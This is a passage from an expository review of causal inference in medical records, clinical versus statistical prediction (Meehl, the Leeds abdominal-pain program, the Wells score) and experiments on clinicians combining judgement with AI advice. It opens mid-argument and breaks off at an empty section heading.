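Asthma now seems to halve the risk of death, but only because the hospital's records leave out most of the mild cases among people without asthma. A researcher who knew how the hospital chose its patients could compare people with and without asthma whose cases were equally severe, and the difference would disappear.

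### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Doctors disagree about causes, and a computer often can't settle the disagreement by finding the right causal diagram in patient records.

| | Poor sleep | Good sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 30 | 10 |
| No pain | 20 | 40 |

In one diagram, pain causes poor sleep. Three numbers specify it: 40% of patients have pain, 75% of those with pain sleep poorly, and a third of those without pain sleep poorly. It predicts that 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of patients will have both problems. In the other diagram, poor sleep causes pain. There, 50% of patients sleep poorly, 60% of poor sleepers have pain, and 20% of good sleepers have pain. It predicts that 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% will have both. The two diagrams also give the same percentages for the other three combinations of pain and sleep, and they would still match even with a million patients.

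The two diagrams imply different treatment effects, however. If a pill gave everyone good sleep, 40% would still have pain under the first diagram, but only 20% under the second. A randomized trial of the pill could distinguish between them.

Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* that this problem can remain even when researchers know the mathematical form of the link between an outcome and its causes. They instead use data from several settings, such as different hospitals. If a set of variables includes all the direct causes of an outcome and none of its effects, its link to the outcome should be the same in every setting. Their program tests every combination of variables and keeps those whose link to the outcome does not change between settings.

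This works only if the setting has no direct effect on the outcome. Hospitals with better nursing may have fewer deaths among identical patients, which would violate this condition. The program should then usually return no answer rather than a wrong one.

Researchers can also ask an LLM to suggest the arrows. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 about a hundred pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and it identified the cause in 97% of them. But the pairs had been public for years, and the researchers found signs that GPT-4 had memorized part of the dataset. Newer models are much stronger, but the asthma example would be a poor test of them because it has been described so often. A hospital's unwritten habits, such as which patients its doctors admit as a precaution, would be a harder test. An LLM can learn about those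 habits only if someone tells it, and, as the sleep example shows, the hospital's records may not be enough to check whether it guessed correctly.

### Whether causal variables make predictions travel better

Many researchers have hoped that causal knowledge would also improve ordinary prediction. They argue that a link that reflects how the body works should hold in any hospital, while one that reflects local habits may not. A model restricted to causes should then lose less accuracy in a new hospital.

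Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them on health. They used published research and medical advice to sort the variables in each dataset. For diabetes, they counted sex, education, marital status and past smoking as clear causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because people may change their habits after a diagnosis, and high blood pressure and heart disease as mainly effects. The table gives the number of variables in five of the tasks.

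| Task | All variables | At least arguably causal | Clearly causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Return to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models and tested each in its original setting and a new one. For diabetes, the new setting was people of a different race. In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were the most accurate in both settings, allowing for statistical uncertainty. In all five tasks where the researchers could test it, models that used both causes and effects of the outcome were more accurate in the new setting than models that used only causes.

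It's not surprising that a model with 7,491 variables beats one with five. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome every time. It is more telling that the causal models generally didn't lose less accuracy in the new setting, which we would expect if causal links were more stable. The one exception was death in hospital, where the accuracy of the model with only clear causes held steady because it predicted the same outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, models using the larger "arguably causal" sets of variables lost about as much accuracy as those using the full sets.

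Five causal training methods designed to find stable links never did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal variables. Programs that search for causes in data usually found none. The most successful one found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and it implausibly listed the number of weeks a person had worked that year as a cause of unemployment.

An earlier study had also found little gain in prediction. Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, trained models on hospital records to minimize

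prediction error + λ × Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight on variable i, cᵢ is the estimated probability that this variable is not a cause, and λ sets how much that matters. The variables that the models ranked highest were more often real causes, but the predictions were only about as good as those of ordinary models.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's data did not meet the conditions of the theory. They re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps between the causal and full models. Many of the supposed causes had links to the outcome that varied between settings, and many other variables had stable links. For example, the links between income and both race and place of birth changed a lot. Either these variables were not causes, or something unmeasured was distorting their effects.

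Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the full model should fail. In a simplified version of their example, the outcome is

y = x + s × r + noise.

The link between x and y is fixed, but the link between r and y depends on s, which is 1 in the training data and may differ in the new setting. If x, r and the noise are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error in the new setting is 1 + (1 − s)² for a model that uses both variables and 1 + s² for a model that uses only x.

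| s in the new setting | Error with x and r | Error with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The full model predicts better until the link with r has lost half its strength, so leaving out an unstable variable is worthwhile only when the change is large. The example is about stability rather than causes, because r enters the equation in the same way as x. To decide which variables to leave out, a hospital would have to know in advance which links will change.

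The reply explains why the theory could fail in these datasets, but it doesn't give a real dataset in which causal variables predict better. None of the three datasets was about predicting illness or death. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical tasks in which causal methods might help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital with a model trained on hospital patients. Patients outside hospital wouldn't get the treatment that made asthma look protective, so the link between asthma and death could reverse, as in the last row of the table.

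### Imitating a trial with hospital records

Causal knowledge is more clearly useful for estimating the effects of treatments. To deal with confounding, researchers can describe the randomized trial they would like to run, then use patient records to imitate it as closely as possible. They decide who would have been eligible, which treatments to compare, which outcome to measure and when follow-up starts.

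Doutreligne and colleagues did this for albumin, a protein solution that doctors sometimes add to ordinary intravenous fluids for patients with sepsis. Pooled results from real trials had shown that albumin has no effect on deaths on average, so the researchers knew that a good imitation should show the same. They took 18,121 patients with sepsis from one Boston hospital, 3,559 of whom had received albumin in their first 24 hours in intensive care. The two groups were very different. Emergency admissions made up 57% of those given only ordinary fluids and 31% of those given albumin.

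The 24-hour limit matters because patients have to survive long enough to receive a treatment. Suppose albumin does nothing, and 20 of 100 patients die on the first day, before anyone receives it. On the second day, half of the 80 survivors receive albumin, and 8 in each half die later. If the study counts deaths from admission, 8 of the 40 patients given albumin died (20%), compared with 28 of the other 60 (47%), so a useless treatment appears to more than halve the risk of death. Doutreligne and colleagues found that allowing too long a delay before treatment distorted their results in this way.

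They then used expert knowledge to choose which common causes to adjust for. As they added more, the estimate moved towards the result of the real trials. The most reliable method combined two learned models, one predicting who receives albumin and one predicting who dies, and can give the right answer if either model is right. Domain knowledge clearly mattered in this hybrid, because a learned model could not have made up for a badly chosen starting time or a missing common cause.

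However, this was one treatment, and the researchers judged their methods by whether they reproduced a known answer. RCT-DUPLICATE (2023) used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The imitations' results correlated with the trials' results at 0.82, and about two thirds of the imitations gave an estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed the researchers to imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after the main analysis, so these two correlations are weaker evidence than the overall one.

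Heyard and colleagues (2024) later linked much of the disagreement to three differences in design. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record it. Some required patients to stop their existing drugs. Others tested slow-acting drugs, which patients in ordinary care often stop taking too soon. In such cases the imitation partly measured a different effect from the trial, and better adjustment for common causes would not have corrected that.

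Imitations of trials are most useful where no trial exists, but then there is no trial result to check them against. Doutreligne and colleagues also estimated the effect of albumin in smaller groups. It seemed to work better in men, people over 60 and patients with septic shock. Earlier studies, including a randomized trial, had already found a benefit in septic shock. The apparent differences by age and sex still need to be tested in a trial, as do the treatment policies that other researchers have learned from sepsis records.

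## Clinical judgment compared and combined with statistical formulas

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Clinicians can still improve a prediction by supplying facts and opinions that the formula lacks.

### Gathering facts and combining them

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl framed this debate by distinguishing between gathering facts about a patient and combining them into a prediction. A surgeon who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds it rigid has gathered a fact. She can then weigh it against other facts in her head, which is clinical prediction, or enter it into a formula, which is statistical prediction. Meehl argued for formulas only as a way to combine facts, so a prediction can be statistical in his sense and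 still depend on a surgeon's examination.

About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one will obviously keep him at home. A doctor may similarly know something unusual about a patient that makes a normally reliable formula useless.

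Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many "broken-leg" exceptions.

### What 136 studies found

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

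In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of this research, 64 of 136 studies favored the formula, 64 found little difference and 8 favored the clinicians. A study counted as favoring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Clinicians with more experience did not do noticeably better against the formulas.

Many of these studies were about subjects outside medicine, such as parole, success at college and company bankruptcy, which is one objection to applying their results to doctors. Grove and Meehl looked for fields in which clinicians did better and found none. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and doctors were not over-represented among them. This is a reasonable reply, but an average over so many fields is weak evidence about any particular medical decision.

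In most of the studies, clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. This weakens another objection, that researchers deny clinicians the information they normally use. Extra information did not always help, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. But in some of the studies, clinicians had only the formula's data, so they could not use any private information.

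### Studies of medical diagnosis alone

A later review of medical diagnosis alone was much less favorable to formulas. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that tested a rule and clinicians on the same patients. The conditions included blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. The review included only rules tested on patients other than those used to develop them.

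Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients each method would clear of the disease and how many of those patients actually had it. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms, so no rule did better on both measures.

The largest tabulated study comparing judgment alone with a rule involved 7,940 emergency patients with suspected clots in the lungs. Doctors classified 68% of them as low risk, and 3.1% of that group had a clot. The Wells score, a standard checklist, classified 69% as low risk, and 3.2% of that group had a clot.

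The two reviews differ partly because they measured different things. A rule designed to miss almost no cases will raise many false alarms, which lowers its overall accuracy even if doctors prefer such a rule. Sanders and colleagues think that most of the trade-offs they found reflect the thresholds that the rules and the clinicians used. The clinicians also saw real patients in person, and in many studies they had to record their findings on a structured form, which may have improved their judgment. The evidence is not strong, because 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

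### Letting experts choose and arithmetic combine

A formula does not need large amounts of data if experts choose what goes into it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that a very crude method works well. Experts choose the variables and say whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. A researcher then puts the variables on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights:

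score = ±z₁ ± z₂ ± z₃ …

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above or below average on that variable.

In one of Dawes's examples, people predicted the grades of students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. A formula that weighted the predictors equally reached 0.60, slightly better than a regression, which reached 0.57 on students it had not been fitted to.

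Equal weights work because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose the correct weights for two variables are 2 and 1, and the variables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The score with equal weights then has a correlation of

(2 + 1)(1 + 0.5) / √[(2 + 2 × 0.5)(2² + 1² + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1)] = 4.5 / √21 = 0.98

with the correct score, so the two rank people almost identically. A regression on a small sample can easily get the weights more wrong than that. Getting a sign wrong, or leaving out an important variable, does more damage, and this is where the experts' knowledge is useful. With enough data, fitted weights should do better, and Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas generally outperformed simple sums.

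CURB65 is a medical example of equal weights, since each of its five findings counts for one point. An older example is a scale Wittman published in 1941 to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Clinicians rated 30 facts about each patient, some of them quite vague, and the weights came from judgments about earlier research rather than from a regression. Grove and Meehl give results for five grades of outcome, which work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatric staff across all 343 patients. The staff who rated the outcomes may have been influenced by their own predictions, but that would have made the psychiatrists look better.

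Dawes also describes a study of 193 people who died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated overall severity. The overall rating was almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a regression on the ratings of the separate features did predict it. This means the doctors could not combine the relevant features they recognized into a useful prediction.

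### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The best-known medical test of Meehl's idea began in Leeds in 1971. Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program to diagnose the cause of sudden abdominal pain, which is usually harmless but may be a sign of appendicitis or another condition that needs urgent surgery. Doctors questioned and examined the patient, and the program combined their findings.

The program used Bayes' rule. It started with how common each of seven conditions was, then multiplied by how often each of the patient's symptoms occurred in that condition. Suppose that 28 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and 49 have pain with no clear cause, which were the actual proportions in Leeds. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a patient has two symptoms. They occur in 60% and 80% of people with appendicitis, and in 15% and 30% of those with unexplained pain. Ignoring the other conditions,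 the calculation is

- appendicitis: 28 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 13.4
- unexplained pain: 49 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 2.2.

The probability of appendicitis is therefore 13.4/(13.4 + 2.2), or 86%. Multiplying like this assumes that the symptoms are unrelated among people with the same condition, which is rarely exactly true.

The team first tested the program on 304 patients without showing its answers to the doctors treating them. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). The program's errors include eight patients whose conditions were not on its list and two whose doctors could not agree on the symptoms. The senior doctors often saw patients several hours later, when the diagnosis should have been easier.

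Much of the difference came from appendicitis. The senior doctors diagnosed it in 27 people whose pain had no clear cause, and the program did so in 6. The program also recognized 84 of the 85 real cases, while the doctors recognized 75.

### Probabilities from records or from memory

The program relied on doctors for the symptoms but on patient records for the probabilities. Collecting those records was slow, so the Leeds team tried replacing them with guesses from six clinicians and compared the two versions on 472 patients. Hasman reports in a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, that the program was significantly less accurate with the guesses. The team concluded that it still needed large surveys of real patients.

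Clinicians' guesses are sometimes better than that. In *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull checked nearly 1,000 probabilities that three pediatric cardiologists had guessed for a program about congenital heart disease. Compared with data from 200 babies, the guesses were generally reliable, though somewhat too extreme. Because the cardiologists gave ranges rather than exact figures, the researchers could treat each guess as if it came from a certain number of patients, then update it as real patients arrived.

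### When the feedback stopped

The Leeds doctors improved during the study. After 552 patients, the program's accuracy was 91.5% and the senior doctors' was 81.2% (de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks, 1974). The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery had fallen from 36% to 4%, and surgeons were performing far fewer unnecessary operations.

After the study closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels. The researchers suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from having to describe each patient precisely enough for a computer. If so, the doctors had not permanently learned to diagnose better, and they might have gained some of the benefit without the program's calculations.

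### Eight hospitals, before and after

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested the program with inexperienced doctors in a much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. It covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals, 4,075 before the program arrived and 12,662 afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half.

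Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors making a diagnosis for more patients. The share of patients left without a diagnosis, which counted as an error, fell from 14% to 2%. If the extra diagnoses were right about as often as the others, they explain roughly 8 of the 20 percentage points gained.

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided the doctors into groups with different kinds of support. All the groups used a structured form that listed what to ask and look for.

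| Support | First diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| None (before the study) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback on past diagnoses | 68% or more |

The form alone produced more than half the improvement seen with the form and computer together. The form can be seen as written domain knowledge, since experts chose its questions.

Doctors with the computer did better than doctors without it (augmentation). There is no sign that they also did better than the program alone (complementarity), which was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where its answer could be checked. That figure excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed too obvious to need a computer, and including them raises it above 70%. The comparison with the program is rough because the doctors' figures cover different patients.

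A before-and-after study can't show that the program caused the improvement, because hospitals might have been getting better anyway and doctors may take more care when they know someone is checking their work. Adams and colleagues say that the types of patient were similar in both periods and that a staggered start in four hospitals dealt with the effect of being observed. They decided against randomizing patients because it would have been difficult to organize and unlike normal use, and because the program was partly meant to educate doctors.

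The way the study judged diagnoses could also have made the doctors look more accurate than they were. It followed patients only until they left hospital or died, and compared the first diagnosis with the final one. If a doctor wrongly sent someone home with "unexplained pain", the two diagnoses would match unless the patient came back. Three of the hospitals admitted a smaller share of patients once they had the program (47%, down from 56%), so there may have been more chances for this to happen.

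The share of patients who died fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The fall in burst appendixes is stronger evidence that patients benefited, because surgeons can see whether an appendix has burst.

### Other hospitals and other doctors

The program was much less accurate outside Leeds. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Graham Sutton (1989) tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

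One reason may be that the probabilities did not suit other hospitals. Hasman points out that different referral habits change how common each condition is. In the invented example, a hospital that receives more patients with minor complaints might find that 10 in 100 patients have appendicitis and 67 have unexplained pain. The same two symptoms would then imply a 61% chance of appendicitis instead of 86%. Doctors in different places also used the same medical terms differently, so two surgeons might enter different symptoms for the same patient.

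The result also depends on which doctors are compared. The CLRC, a machine learning centre at Royal Holloway in London, used records of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain from an Edinburgh hospital. A simple Bayesian program was right in 74% of cases, compared with 76% for consultants, 65% for middle-grade doctors and 61% for junior doctors. A hospital could therefore reasonably want such a program for its junior doctors but not its consultants.

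In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review published in 1989, the same year as the Scottish test, Sutton accepted that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the program. He credited mostly the forms and partly the feedback, and argued that future work should concentrate on those. The eight-hospital study supports his view of the forms, but doctors there did even better when they also had the computer.

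Few hospitals kept using the abdominal pain program. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987, but only two still used it routinely a year later. Hasman blames the five minutes it took per patient, and adds that doctors seldom seek help when they feel sure of themselves. In a study of another program, for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

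### Doctors who can overrule a rule

In four of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, clinicians knew what a rule recommended and could disagree with it. The table compares their decisions with the rule alone. "Caught" is the share of patients with the condition whom each method identified, and "cleared" is the share without it whom each method ruled out.

| Suspected condition | Patients | Rule alone | Clinician with rule |
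|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 830 | 90% caught, 92% cleared | 100% caught, 91% cleared |
| Clot in the lungs | 277 | 72% caught, 64% cleared | 89% caught, 67% cleared |
| Clot in a deep vein | 1,002 | 95% caught, 57% cleared | 98% caught, 24% cleared |
| Neck injury | 1,974 | 100% caught, 43% cleared | 100% caught, 38% cleared |

Clinicians improved on the rule for clots in the lungs. They also seem to have improved on it for appendicitis, although mild cases that settled without surgery might never have counted as missed. For clots in a deep vein, they caught about four more cases but failed to rule out a clot in nearly 290 more people who had none. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the cost of further tests and the danger of a missed clot. For neck injuries, overriding the rule only added false alarms.

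These studies show what clinicians' judgment added to a rule. None of them compared clinicians who had a rule with clinicians who had none, so they don't show how much the rule helped the clinicians.

### Putting the doctor's opinion into the formula

Researchers can use a doctor's opinion as one of a formula's inputs instead of letting her overrule the formula. The Wells score for lung clots, for example, gives 3 of a possible 12.5 points if the doctor thinks no other diagnosis is more likely.

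The doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is more likely may supply much of the score's value. In a study of 607 patients that Sanders and colleagues include, that opinion alone identified 54% of the clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 76% of the other patients. The full score, with its usual cut-off of four points, identified 59% and correctly ruled out a clot in 78%. The study had only 61 clots, so chance could explain the difference.

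For a numerical estimate, the usual method is a regression that takes the model's prediction and the doctor's as inputs:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (model's log-odds) + c × (doctor's log-odds).

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Past cases determine a, b and c. If the doctor's estimate adds no information beyond the model's, c should be close to zero. Suppose that a is 0 and that b and c are both 0.5. If the model gives a patient a 30% risk of death and the doctor estimates 60%, the combined risk is 44%.

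The largest early test of this approach was SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill adults in hospital. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (1995), Knaus and colleagues built the study's model from the records of 4,301 patients, using facts such as diagnosis, age and blood test results from the third day of the study, and tested it on 4,028 later patients. They also asked the patients' physicians to estimate the chance of survival.

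| Prediction of survival for six months | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 |
| Physicians | about the same as the model |
| Both combined | 0.82 |

The gain was modest, but it is an example of complementarity. Mathematically, averaging two equally good predictors should produce such a gain if their errors are not too highly correlated.

Some of the physicians' apparent insight may have come from their influence on patients' outcomes. If a physician expects a patient to die and therefore advises against life support, the prediction is more likely to come true. A formula that includes the physician's estimate would then look more accurate even if the estimate added no information about the patient's illness.

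### Testing whether doctors know something extra

A doctor can be less accurate than a formula and still know something the formula leaves out. For example, she might combine the recorded facts badly but notice an important sign that nobody recorded. Comparing her accuracy with the formula's would not reveal this.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for it. If doctors use only the recorded facts, then among patients whose recorded facts are identical, their decisions should be unrelated to what happens:

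P(outcome | facts, decision) = P(outcome | facts).

The test looks for evidence against this in four steps.

1. Find pairs of patients with the same recorded facts, or nearly the same.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions for these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the swapped decisions contain as few errors as the real ones.

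Suppose two patients look identical in their medical records. The doctor admitted one, who turned out to need urgent treatment, and sent home the other, who was fine. Swapping the decisions would create two errors. Over many such pairs, swaps would remove errors as often as they created them if the doctor were only guessing.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the 3,617 patients with gut bleeding mentioned earlier, who had come to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. The recorded facts were the nine used by the Glasgow-Blatchford score, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A discharge counted as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days.

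By overall accuracy, the score did better than the physicians.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

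"High-risk" here means patients who went on to have one of the bad outcomes. Overall accuracy gives a needless admission the same weight as sending home someone in danger, and physicians clearly don't. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have led to roughly 450 fewer admissions than the physicians made, but about 30 more patients who had a bad outcome would have been sent home. A hospital could reasonably prefer either policy.

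The physicians nonetheless knew something that the nine facts did not include. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had been guessing, a split at least this favorable to them would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

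The evidence that physicians had extra information is therefore very strong, but the information changed few decisions. Random swapping would leave about 22 of the 44 pairs the wrong way round instead of 2. That is 40 more errors among 2,000 patients, so the information improved accuracy by about two percentage points. It might help more if physicians used it only to adjust the score, instead of admitting nearly everyone.

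The physicians' decisions may also explain part of this result, because they can affect the outcomes used to judge them. A patient on a ward can have an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome and makes the admission correct. If the same patient had gone home and the bleeding had stopped by itself, the discharge would also have counted as correct. The physicians could therefore look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and because they could see whether discharged patients returned. But they acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

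The extra information may also be ordinary, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and a physician can ask about them, but the score leaves them out. Testing whether physicians know anything that is not in the full medical record is harder, because few patients match on hundreds of facts. Alur and colleagues suggest that other statistical methods would work better there, such as checking whether a model predicts new cases more accurately when it also receives the physician's decision.

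## Experiments in which clinicians receive a model's advice

Researchers can give clinicians a model's advice on written cases or stored images with known diagnoses, then score the clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together. In these experiments, clinicians usually do better with advice than without it, but often worse than the model alone.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment reported how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. The tasks ranged from recognizing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews.

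They put such different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
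| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with a model did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did better alone (complementarity). The gain over people alone may be somewhat overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

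Doctors took part in only some of the experiments, alongside students and people recruited online. The meta-analysis compared results by eleven features, such as the type of task and the type of AI, but not by field of work. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have used an LLM. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to what happens when a doctor today reads a model's diagnosis.

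### Why the stronger partner matters

The meta-analysis describes an experiment in which the same kind of AI advice helped with one task and fell short on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

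A simpler possibility is that people give their own opinion too much weight, however accurate it is. Suppose someone always gives her own estimate a weight of 70% and the model's 30%, and their typical errors are 4 and 6 mmHg, with a correlation of 0.3. The formula for averaging two predictions then gives the typical error of the combined estimate.

| | Her error | Model's error | Error of the combination |
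|---|---|---|---|
| She is better | 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| The model is better | 6 | 4 | 4.7 |

The same habit produces complementarity in the first row but leaves her less accurate than the model in the second. The advice still helps her more in the second row, where her error falls by 1.3 instead of 0.2. The experiments also found larger gains over people alone when the AI outperformed people. Both explanations may be partly true, and we can't separate them using the averages.

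### Practice and feedback

People may need practice to learn how much to rely on a model, and most experiments gave them little. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the meta-analysis had one session of about 30 cases, without practice cases or correct answers. They compared studies in which participants were told the correct answers with studies in which they weren't. The figures are again Hedges' g relative to the better of the person or the model alone.

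| Studies | With correct answers | Without correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| AI explained its advice | 0.30 | −0.31 |

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions that gave people both explanations and correct answers, and the estimate of 0.30 has an uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways that made the combination work better.

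Doctors would often find it harder than participants in an experiment to learn this way. A radiologist may wait months to hear whether a shadow was cancer, or never hear. When the Leeds doctors stopped getting feedback on their diagnoses of abdominal pain, their accuracy slipped back.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists weigh an AI's predictions. The radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The data include 140 radiologists, about half of whom had used AI tools before.

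Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image.

To see how these mistakes work, suppose that 20% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist's reading of the X-ray, taken alone, multiplies the odds by some factor, and so does the model's. The final odds are

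odds = 1/4 × (her factor)^a × (model's factor)^b,

where a and b are the weights. If the two readings were unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, both weights should be 1. But suppose they have a correlation of 0.5, and the model is one and a half times as good at separating sick patients from healthy ones. For bell-shaped readings, the best weights are then about 0.33 for the radiologist and 0.89 for the model.

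In the table, her factor is 4. The model's factor is 4 when it agrees with her and 1/4 when it disagrees.

| How she combines the readings | Probability if the model agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 58% | 10% |
| As if unrelated (a = 1, b = 1) | 80% | 20% |
| As if unrelated, with half weight for the model (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 67% | 33% |

When the model agrees with her, she becomes too confident because she counts the same shadow twice, and giving the model less weight partly corrects this. When the model disagrees, the two mistakes push in the same direction. She is then furthest from the best answer in exactly the cases where advice could change her mind. (The figures are invented, and real radiologists' weights will vary.)

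The clinical history was also beneficial, and in this experiment only the radiologists had it, so they could add information that the model lacked. They lost this potential gain when they combined the history with the model's advice.

### Deliberately bad advice

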